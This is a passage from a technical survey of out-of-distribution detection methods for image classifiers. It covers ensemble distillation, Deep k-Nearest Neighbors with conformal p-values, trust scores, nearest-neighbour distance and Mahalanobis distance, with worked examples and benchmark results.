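which is smallest when q equals p̄. Someone still has to train all M members and then the student, but afterwards only the student needs storing and running. Wen and colleagues trace the idea to work by Bucila and colleagues in 2006, which Hinton and colleagues developed further in 2015.

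A student network trained to match only the ensemble's average prediction does not learn how much the members disagree. The average can be the same whether every member is uncertain or the members make confident but conflicting predictions, so even a student that matches it perfectly gives the same output in both cases.

A student trained only on the ensemble's averaged prediction can reproduce the entropy of that prediction, which is a reasonable score for catching errors on known classes. It cannot reproduce the members' disagreement or their average entropy. Giving the student one output per member, or a separate output trained to predict the disagreement, can preserve this information.

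Even a student that copies the ensemble perfectly on the training data may behave differently elsewhere, just as two ensemble members can. Members also tend to agree on examples they have all trained on, so the student learns little from those examples about how the members differ. Adding images from other sources can help, and these don't need labels because the student learns from the ensemble's predictions. The student still needs testing on kinds of unfamiliar input that the added images didn't include.

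### A check before relying on a cheap ensemble

Accuracy and calibration don't reveal whether the members of a cheap ensemble really differ. A direct check is to count how often two members f and g predict different classes on N inputs:

$$d(f,g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[f(x_n)\neq g(x_n)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the predicted classes differ and 0 when they match. The check has four steps:

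1. Train two ordinary networks of the same design on the same data from different random starts.
2. Measure how often they disagree on held-out familiar data and on shifted data, such as corrupted images or images from another camera.
3. Measure the same thing for every pair of members in the cheap ensemble, and take the average.
4. Compare the two figures on each dataset, along with the accuracy of the individual members.

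If the independent networks disagree on 5% of familiar images and 30% of shifted ones, a substitute whose members disagree on 0.3% and 2% is almost a single network. One whose members disagree on 4% and 25% has kept most of the variety. A disagreement rate of 5% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, but on a few dozen images the error would be too large.

The check includes accuracy because inaccurate members also disagree. Two networks that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of inputs, while two that are each 80% accurate can differ on as many as 40%. An early snapshot may therefore seem to add useful diversity when it is only undertrained. Entropy-based disagreement is also worth calculating, since members can choose the same class with different probabilities. For networks that predict numbers, the variance between members replaces d.

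An ensemble that passes this test may still be a poor detector, as happened with the covariance penalty on the weaker classifier. The next step is to compare its AUROC and FPR95 with those of a single network's softmax confidence, on the kinds of unfamiliar input expected in use. A simple alternative is to average the predictions of the two reference networks, which makes a deep ensemble of two. In the ImageNet test by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, two members reduced error about half as much as ten did.

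## Checking a prediction against training examples at every layer

Ensembles compare the predictions of several networks, but one can also compare a single network's prediction with the examples it was trained on. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a method for this called DkNN. At every layer, it finds the training examples whose features are closest to those of the new input and counts how many have a different label from the predicted one.

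Checking every layer can expose mistakes that aren't apparent from the output alone. If a network classifies a picture of a panda as a school bus, the picture's features in the early layers may still be close to those of other panda pictures.

### From neighbours to a p-value

DkNN takes an ordinary trained network and changes only how it makes predictions:

1. Run every training example through the network and store the output of each layer, along with the example's label.
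2. Run the new input through the network and find, at each layer, the k training examples with the closest outputs.
3. For each candidate label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a set of held-out labelled examples, called the calibration set. The share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high is the candidate label's p-value.
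5. Predict the label with the largest p-value.

If Ω_λ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer λ, the count for input x and candidate label j is

$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\bigl|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\bigr|$$

and the p-value is

$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

where A holds the counts of the calibration examples, each calculated for its true label.

The calibration examples must be ones the network was not trained on. A training example would be its own nearest neighbour at every layer, and training has already adjusted the features to fit it. Its count would be unusually low, which would make ordinary new inputs look suspicious by comparison.

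Papernot and McDaniel calculate two numbers from the p-values. Credibility is the p-value of the predicted label, and it measures how well the training data support the prediction. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, and it measures how clearly the training data rule out every other label. This confidence differs from softmax confidence.

The method needs a lot of storage, because early layers can produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. Storing 10,000 numbers from one layer for each of 60,000 training images takes 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number. To speed up the search, Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar feature vectors into the same groups so that the program compares the input with only a short list of candidates.

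### A worked example

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so each input has 15 neighbours. The ten calibration examples have counts of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The table shows two handwritten digits that DkNN classifies as a 3.

| Neighbours' labels | Count for "3" | Credibility | Count for the runner-up | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen 3s, one 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 14 | 1.0 |
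| Seven 3s, five 5s, three 8s | 8 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Eight of the ten calibration counts are 1 or more, so the credibility of the first prediction is 0.8. Only one count is 8 or more, so the credibility of the second is 0.1. No calibration count reaches 10, so the runner-up class has a p-value of zero in both cases and the confidence of both predictions is 1.0.

Confidence doesn't reflect the difference because a runner-up label can never have more than half of the neighbours. With 15 neighbours, at least 8 have a different label, so the runner-up's p-value is above zero only if some calibration example had equally little support for its true label. Such examples are rare when the classifier is accurate, so confidence is usually high. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs, while credibility varied, which makes credibility more informative.

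### What the p-value guarantees

Conformal prediction is a general method for attaching statistical guarantees to the output of any classifier. Its central idea is to compare a new input's score with the scores of held-out calibration examples. It assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption.

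The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Take n calibration examples and one new familiar input, and sort their n + 1 counts. If there are no ties, the new input is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it is among the m highest is m/(n + 1). The usual conformal p-value therefore includes the new input in the comparison:

$$p=\frac{1+|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{n+1}$$

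For a familiar input, the probability that this p-value is at most β is no more than β, as *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) sets out. Rejecting every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore wrongly rejects at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. The guarantee applies to the p-value of the true label, but it also holds for credibility, which is the largest p-value of any label and so can't be smaller.

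The DkNN formula leaves out the new input. Including it would change the credibilities in the worked example from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.82 and 0.18, and both confidences from 1.0 to 0.91. With several hundred calibration examples, the difference is negligible.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. In practice a system uses the same set for every input, so the p-values depend on each other, and an unrepresentative set shifts the false-alarm rate for all of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence as the main challenge when testing many inputs for outliers. With 750 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.05, the actual rate will usually be between about 3.4% and 6.5%. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) developed p-values with a stronger guarantee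 that holds for the particular data in hand, not just on average.

Conformal prediction does not guarantee how many OOD inputs will get a low p-value. For example, a score that is zero for every input gives every input a p-value of 1. This score satisfies the conformal guarantee because it never raises a false alarm, but it also never detects an OOD input.

DkNN relies on mixed labels among an input's neighbours to detect that the input is OOD. Every input has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If a letter I is closest to handwritten 1s at every layer, all its neighbours have the same label and its credibility is 1.0. A separate approach measures the distance to the neighbours and ignores their labels.

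The calibration set also has to be free of unfamiliar examples. Suppose two are added to the set in the worked example, with counts of 10 and 12. The p-value of the poorly supported 3 rises from 0.1 to 3/12, or 0.25, which makes the 3 harder to flag. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often has this effect, so the test raises fewer false alarms than intended but also catches fewer real outliers.

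### Results on unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers and GTSRB traffic signs, which come in 43 classes. They used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration examples, or 850 for the traffic signs. DkNN's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's on all three datasets.

For the two digit classifiers, they measured average credibility on images from another dataset and on test images rotated by 45 degrees.

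| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

According to the paper's list of contributions, DkNN's credibility on such inputs is below 10%, but this is true only of the MNIST classifier. The rotated images are an example of covariate shift, so low credibility on them is useful only to the extent that the classifier gets them wrong.

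### Comparing a p-value with a probability

Papernot and McDaniel conclude from these averages that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs. But the two scores are on different scales. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, so even a network that gave every digit the same probability would average 10%, compared with DkNN's 6%.

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence on familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. Without ties, the p-value of the true label is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.5, however accurate the classifier is. Ties raise the average. In the worked example, the calibration examples' own p-values average 0.58. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, reimplemented DkNN and found an average credibility of 0.66 on ordinary MNIST digits, although it classified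 98.8% of them correctly. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, softmax confidence on familiar images was almost always above 0.8.

An invented example shows how misleading the averages can be. Suppose the two scores have the following values:

| Score | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Between 0.80 and 1 | Always 0.33 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Credibility | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Always 0.06 | 0.94 | 100% |

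Softmax confidence separates the two groups perfectly. Credibility has the lower average on unfamiliar inputs, but 6% of familiar inputs have an even lower credibility. A threshold of 0.05 would accept 95% of familiar inputs, but also every unfamiliar input.

One can compare the two scores fairly by calculating AUROC and FPR95 for each or by putting both on the same scale. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that conformal p-values can be built from any score, including softmax confidence. If only 1% of calibration digits have a softmax confidence of 0.33 or less, a letter with that confidence gets a p-value of about 0.01, which is lower than DkNN's average of 0.06. Papernot and McDaniel's averages are evidence that credibility falls on unfamiliar images, but not that it detects them better than softmax confidence does.

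Their test on familiar images has a similar problem. They grouped test images by credibility and compared each group's accuracy with its credibility, reasoning that the two should match. They acknowledge that softmax confidence looked better by this standard. But credibility is a p-value, not an estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. Even if a classifier made no mistakes, up to 10% of familiar inputs would have a credibility of 0.1 or less.

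Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting MNIST predictions with a credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 91.15%, which implies that they counted rejected digits as errors. The threshold therefore rejected correct answers for 7.68% of the digits. Only 1.17% of the classifier's answers were wrong, so even if the threshold rejected all of those, about 87% of the rejected answers were correct. Reading a credibility of 0.1 as a 10% chance of being right would badly underestimate the classifier.

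### Using the neighbours as evidence

When an answer has high credibility but contradicts the recorded label, the label may be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel looked through the MNIST and SVHN test sets for such cases. They found a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9 and a house number 5 labelled as a 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer had apparently corrected from a 5 to a 0. In two SVHN images, the label was for a partly cropped digit at the edge, not the one in the centre. They found no labelling errors among the traffic signs.

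The paper shows only a selection of the images and doesn't report what share of the flagged cases were real errors. The search is still a practical way to choose labels for a person to check. It is less likely to find an error that is repeated throughout the training data, because the neighbours would have the wrong label too.

The neighbours can also help explain a prediction, because a person can look at them. Papernot and McDaniel examined the neighbours of a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet trained on ImageNet classified as "basketball". Stock and Cissé had earlier used this picture in a study of bias in image classifiers. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images labelled "basketball" that were closest to it in the network's last hidden layer. These images showed seven Black and three white players, often with a ball of similar colour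 in the air.

This suggested that the ball had influenced the prediction. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the picture, the prediction changed to "racket". The closest images with that label all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on a green background, as in the picture of Obama. Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the ball contributed to the original prediction, perhaps along with skin colour.

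Cropping the picture gives stronger evidence than the neighbours do, because it tests what happens when the ball is absent. The neighbours only suggested what to test. They share many features with the input, including clothing, pose and background, so their similarity doesn't show which of these the network used. The search was also limited to the predicted class, so it couldn't show whether images from other classes were closer. Even so, most people can interpret ten pictures more easily than thousands of feature values, and the pictures can suggest which training images to add or remove.

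### Deliberately altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on images produced by three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method makes the same single-step change as the optional adversarial training of deep ensembles. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The table gives the accuracy on the altered images.

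| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| Traffic signs | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
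| Traffic signs | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN was more accurate in every case, with the largest advantage against the Carlini–Wagner attack. A very small change can alter the network's output while leaving the early-layer features close to those of the true class, so many of the neighbours still have the correct label. The basic iterative method often changed the neighbours as well, and DkNN classified fewer than one in five of those images correctly.

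Papernot and McDaniel also report that most of the altered images had a credibility below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would not be practical, because up to half of familiar inputs can also fall below it.

All three attacks targeted the ordinary network without accounting for DkNN. Papernot and McDaniel also ran a more demanding test, in which the attacker knows about the defence. They altered each image so that its first-layer features resembled those of an image from another class. This changed DkNN's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images.

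They reply that the successful attacks had changed what the images showed. In the examples they print, a person would find the altered digit ambiguous or read it as the digit DkNN predicted, which would make DkNN's answer arguably reasonable. But they judged this from example images and did not measure how often people would agree with DkNN. Even when an attack through DkNN's first layer fails, other attacks might succeed. Sitawarin and Wagner later designed a stronger attack that took every layer into account and concluded that DkNN remains vulnerable to small changes.

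DkNN is better than an ordinary network at withstanding attacks designed without it in mind, but its credibility score is not a dependable defence against an attacker who targets DkNN itself.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare distances to different classes instead of counting neighbours' labels. Their purpose is to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, for any kind of classifier. If h(x) is the predicted class, the trust score of input x is

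$$\xi(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from }x\text{ to class }h(x)}$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example. If this distance is 2 for the predicted class and 6 for the nearest other class, the trust score is 6/2, or 3. If the classifier had picked the other class, the score would be 2/6, or 0.33. A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one.

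A single mislabelled training example could distort trust scores. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". Its feature vector lies among those of other cats, so correctly classified cats nearby would seem close to the dog class and get low trust scores. Jiang and colleagues therefore first remove the fraction of each class's training examples that are furthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour within the class. The mislabelled cat is far from most dogs, so this step is likely to remove it.

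They prove that, with enough training data, a sufficiently high trust score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low one means that it disagrees. The proof assumes that when an input is clearly closer to one class than another, the closer class is more probable. It doesn't guarantee that the score predicts errors, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. If a scrawled digit is a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 9 with probability 0.45, the best possible classifier answers 4 and is wrong 45% of the time, so the trust score can show that 4 is a reasonable answer but not that it is correct.

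Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small standard datasets with three kinds of classifier: neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They ranked the test examples by score, then measured how many of the highest-ranked predictions were correct and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. The trust score did better than the classifier's own confidence on all five datasets. Its advantage shrank when they trained a network for longer to make it more accurate.

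Jiang and colleagues also tested the trust score on image classifiers, using the features of networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and found it at best slightly better than softmax confidence. They describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. Using a different layer or first removing unusual training examples made little difference.

Their theory suggests why many dimensions are a problem. One term in their bound on the error of estimating each class's region shrinks in proportion to

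$$n^{-1/(2d)}$$

where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of directions in which the data really vary. This can be much smaller than the number of pixels, which is why neighbour methods can work on images at all. To halve the term when d is 2, one needs 16 times as many examples. When d is 10, one needs about a million times as many. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that the score must fail, but it fits the weak results on images.

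The trust score also may not be a reliable detector of OOD inputs, because it depends on the ratio of two distances and not on their size. Distances of 2 and 6 give a score of 3, and so do distances of 200 and 600. The score approaches 1 for an input very far from all the training data, since the distance between the classes becomes small compared with the distance to either, but it is also near 1 for a familiar digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

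DkNN and the trust score can give different results for the same input. Suppose both methods use the same features and distances, and an unfamiliar input lies 100 units from the predicted class and 103 from the nearest other class. The trust score is 1.03, which indicates doubt. But if all the closest training examples belong to the predicted class, no labels contradict the prediction, and DkNN gives it a credibility of 1.0.

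*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) builds on the trust score. For each class, it measures how similar the input is to the K nearest training examples, then uses these similarities and the classifier's predicted probabilities to judge whether the prediction is correct. This keeps information that the trust score's single ratio loses, such as whether one close example is an exception or part of a group.

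### A direct comparison of detectors

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, tested DkNN and the trust score as OOD detectors on the same images. They also proposed their own detector, JTLA, which uses the neighbours' labels in more detail than DkNN does.

DkNN counts every contradicting label equally. But some mixtures of labels are normal. Suppose that, at some layer, the neighbours of images classified as cats are 80% cats, 18% dogs and 2% ships on average. One new image has eight cats and two dogs among its ten neighbours, and another has eight cats and two ships. DkNN counts two contradicting labels for each. JTLA instead compares the number of neighbours k_i in each class i with the expected share π_i:

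$$T=\sum_i k_i\ln\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

This gives 0.21 for the image with two dogs and 4.61 for the more unusual image with two ships. JTLA then converts each layer's result into a p-value before combining the layers. The conversion matters because labels are usually more mixed in early layers than in late ones, so the same number of contradicting labels can be normal at one layer and suspicious at another.

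Raghuram and colleagues used NotMNIST letters as unfamiliar inputs for an MNIST classifier, and house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured how well each detector ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones, both overall and at thresholds that reject fewer than 5% of familiar images. JTLA did better than DkNN and the trust score in every test.

A fourth detector did better still. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the average of each class, adjusted for how widely the features vary. But it had the advantage of learning from examples of unfamiliar images, while the other three used only familiar ones. Raghuram and colleagues limited this advantage by testing on classes of unfamiliar images it had not seen, though these came from the same datasets as the examples. In practice, one rarely knows in advance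 what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

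## Flagging unfamiliar inputs by distance to the training data

DkNN uses the labels of an input's neighbours but not their distances. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a detector that uses only distance. It flags an input as OOD if its feature vector is too far from those of the training examples. The detector works with an already trained network, without needing labels or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

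### The procedure

1. Run every training example through the network and save its feature vector from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Compute the feature vector of the new input and scale it in the same way.
4. Find the distance from this vector to the k-th closest saved vector.
5. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

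If φ(x) is the feature vector of input x, the k-th neighbour distance is

$$r_k(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert, \qquad z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of the saved, scaled vectors. Sun and colleagues typically set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires only familiar data.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 0.45, and the closest training vectors to a handwritten 1 lie at distances of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.32. The detector accepts the digit because the third distance is below the threshold. DkNN gives full credibility to a letter I whose neighbours are all handwritten 1s, but the distance detector flags the letter if those neighbours lie at 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60.

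### Why the distance reflects density

The distance from an input to its k-th nearest training vector can be used to estimate how densely the training data surround the input. If k of the n training vectors lie within distance r, the density is roughly their share of the data, k/n, divided by the size of the region that contains them. In a plane, the region is a circle of area πr². With 1,000 points, k = 10 and r = 0.1, the density is about 0.01/0.0314, or 0.32. If the tenth point is twice as far away, the density falls to about 0.08.

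Scaled vectors with m features lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the estimate becomes

$$\hat p_{\text{ID}}(z)=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where c is a constant. Since k, n, m and c are the same for every input, a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. A threshold on distance is therefore also a threshold on density.

Sun and colleagues prove that this is the best way to detect OOD inputs under certain assumptions. They suppose that a share ε of all inputs are OOD. They also assume that the features of these inputs are spread evenly, with density c₀, over the region where ID features are sparse, and never fall where ID features are dense. The best possible detector accepts an input if the probability that it is ID is at least some chosen value β. By Bayes' rule, this means accepting it if

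$$p_{\text{ID}}(z)\ge\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon\,c_0}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For example, if half of all inputs are OOD and β is 0.5, the detector should accept an input when the ID density at that input is at least c₀. The theorem shows that a suitable threshold on the k-th neighbour distance gives the same decisions as applying this rule to the estimated density instead of the true one.

The assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly is strong, because near-OOD inputs tend to cluster beside familiar classes. Suppose again that half of all inputs are OOD. In one part of feature space, the ID density is 0.2 and the OOD density is 0.01, so an input there has a 95% probability of being ID. In another part, where an unknown animal resembles a familiar one, the ID density is 0.4 and the OOD density is 4, so the probability is only 9%. A detector that uses only ID density will reject inputs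 from the first part before those from the second.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the estimated density is accurate. The error bound that Sun and colleagues quote contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)). For the values in their CIFAR-10 experiment, k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, this term is 0.99, so even 50,000 examples barely reduce it below 1. If the features varied in only ten directions, the exponent would be 1/10 and the term would be 0.50. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but how well it works has to be measured in experiments.

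### Why the vectors need scaling

The distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Its cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table compares two inputs with a training vector of length 10.

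| Input | Length | Cosine | Distance before scaling | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| OOD | 2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 1.18 |

The OOD input points in a less similar direction, but without scaling it seems closer because its vector is short. Sun and colleagues observed this pattern on ImageNet, where familiar images had longer feature vectors and could therefore be far from one another. Scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points to 38.5%, so without it the detector must have accepted almost every unfamiliar image.

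This test used a network with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, so the benefit may differ with ordinary training. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, also found that OOD inputs have shorter vectors in only some networks. In those networks, scaling discards a difference in length that another score could use.

### Choosing k and the layer

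Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 (about 0.1% of the training examples), 200 for CIFAR-100 (about 0.4%) and 1,000 for ImageNet (about 0.1%). With k = 1, a single stray training example can make an unfamiliar input near it look familiar. With a large k, the detector may flag typical members of rare classes. For example, if a class has only 30 training examples and k is 50, the fiftieth-nearest neighbour of any member belongs to another class and may be far away.

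The exact value of k often matters little. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied the method to radar images with k set to 1, 10 and 100. For one network and test set, it flagged 66%, 72% and 75% of the images respectively. Sun and colleagues also tried averaging the distances to all k neighbours, which worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

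The choice of layer depends on the kind of unfamiliar input expected. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, using their distance-based detector, which replaces the training examples with boxes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding features from three earlier layers raised the AUROC on far-OOD images from 0.835 to 0.900, but lowered it on near-OOD images from 0.796 to 0.771. They explain that early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which differ between a photograph and a handwritten digit but not between two similar kinds of animal.

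### Storage and search

Storing only penultimate-layer vectors takes much less space than storing every layer's outputs, as DkNN does, but the total is still large for a big training set. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, that comes to 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes this memory requirement as a limitation of neighbour methods and uses 16-bit numbers, which halve it.

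Keeping only a random sample of the training examples saves far more. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of ImageNet, about ten images per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 so that k/n stayed the same. The sample performed about as well as the full set, with an FPR95 of 54.3% compared with 54.7% under ordinary training, and 39.2% compared with 38.5% under contrastive training. A sample this small could miss rare kinds of familiar input, but this would hardly change an average over a large test set.

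An exact search compares the input with every saved vector, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications for the full ImageNet set. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast neighbour search. Classifying an image and computing its softmax confidence took 7.0 milliseconds. Classifying it and computing the neighbour distance instead took 10.3 milliseconds with the full training set and 7.0 with the 1% sample. The search adds proportionally more time when the network is small, because a small network takes less time to run. Faiss also offers approximate search, which is faster but may miss some of the closest neighbours.

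### Mahalanobis distance

The main alternative summarises each class by its average feature vector instead of storing the examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, score an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

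Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c. The covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share, measures how much each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together.

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while one that differs by 2 in only the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

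The score is appropriate if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues motivate this assumption by noting that such distributions give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But other distributions do too, so this doesn't prove that a softmax network's features are normal. As further support, they found that assigning images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax.

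The complete Mahalanobis method first changes the input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, then combines the distances from several layers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on house numbers, the FPR95 was 67.5% with softmax confidence and 45.5% with the basic Mahalanobis distance. Adding both steps reduced it to 3.6%. The method weights the layers using validation data, so the result is optimistic if those data included house numbers.

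Sun and colleagues tested the features statistically and rejected the hypothesis that they were normally distributed. But with thousands of examples per class, such a test can detect deviations too small to matter. Müller and Hein give stronger evidence that the deviations matter in practice. In several networks, the lengths of the feature vectors varied much more than normal distributions would allow. In one Swin Transformer, inputs with short vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. The detector therefore accepted as familiar 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar images whose creators had removed any that showed ImageNet classes.

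Müller and Hein's solution is to scale the vectors to length 1 before computing the averages and the covariance, as Sun and colleagues do before finding nearest neighbours. This reduced the Swin Transformer's FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. It also helped with simple artificial images, such as plain black squares, which often produce short vectors. The detector had failed on 10 of 17 kinds of these images, accepting at least 10% of each kind, but failed on none after scaling.

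Mahalanobis distance needs little storage. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the class averages and the covariance matrix take about 25 megabytes, compared with 10.5 gigabytes for all the training vectors. Reports of its speed conflict. Sun and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per image, over three times as long as their neighbour search, whereas *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes Mahalanobis-type methods as significantly faster.

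The programming may explain this. Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix separately for each of the 1,000 classes takes about 4 billion multiplications. Transforming the input once and comparing it with transformed class averages gives the same result with about 6 million.

### Results with ordinary training

Sun and colleagues compared the detectors on CIFAR-10, using five collections of unfamiliar images. The average FPR95 was 29.2% for nearest-neighbour distance, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for the energy score and 57.7% for softmax confidence. Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest-neighbour distance on three of the five collections, including house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9.2% against 28.0%. But it accepted 83.5% of the photographs of places, against 47.8%. Nearest-neighbour distance had the better average because it had no failure this severe.

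The next table shows the results for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ImageNet. The first five columns of figures give the FPR95 in percent.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 0.820 |
| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 55.8 | 87.4 | 0.555 |
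| Neighbour distance | 59.8 | 68.9 | 78.2 | 10.9 | 54.7 | 0.844 |

Neighbour distance has the lowest average FPR95 in the table only because of its result on Textures, a collection of close-up patterns. It did worse than softmax confidence on iNaturalist and Places, and its average AUROC was lower than energy's. Without Textures, the average FPR95 would be 68.9% for neighbour distance, 66.6% for softmax confidence and 60.0% for energy. These figures do not show that neighbour distance is generally better than scores based on the network's output.

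The advantage on Textures also depends on the network. With a Vision Transformer, the nearest-neighbour method accepted 39.9% of the Textures images but only 7.3% of the iNaturalist images. It did better than Mahalanobis distance on all four collections.

Müller and Hein compared 44 ImageNet networks and found a different ranking. Across five collections of unfamiliar images, FPR95 averaged 52.7% for softmax confidence, 53.0% for energy, 48.9% for the nearest-neighbour method, 42.5% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 34.9% for Mahalanobis distance with scaling. The scaled version did better than the nearest-neighbour method on all 44 networks.

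Even networks of the same design can give opposite results. For their ResNet-50 with ordinary training, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of 49.5% for unscaled Mahalanobis distance and 67.8% for nearest-neighbour distance. Sun and colleagues found 87.4% and 54.7%. The two studies used different trained weights and mostly different test images, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. A ranking of methods on one network is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, and scaled Mahalanobis distance should be part of any comparison.

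### Near-OOD inputs

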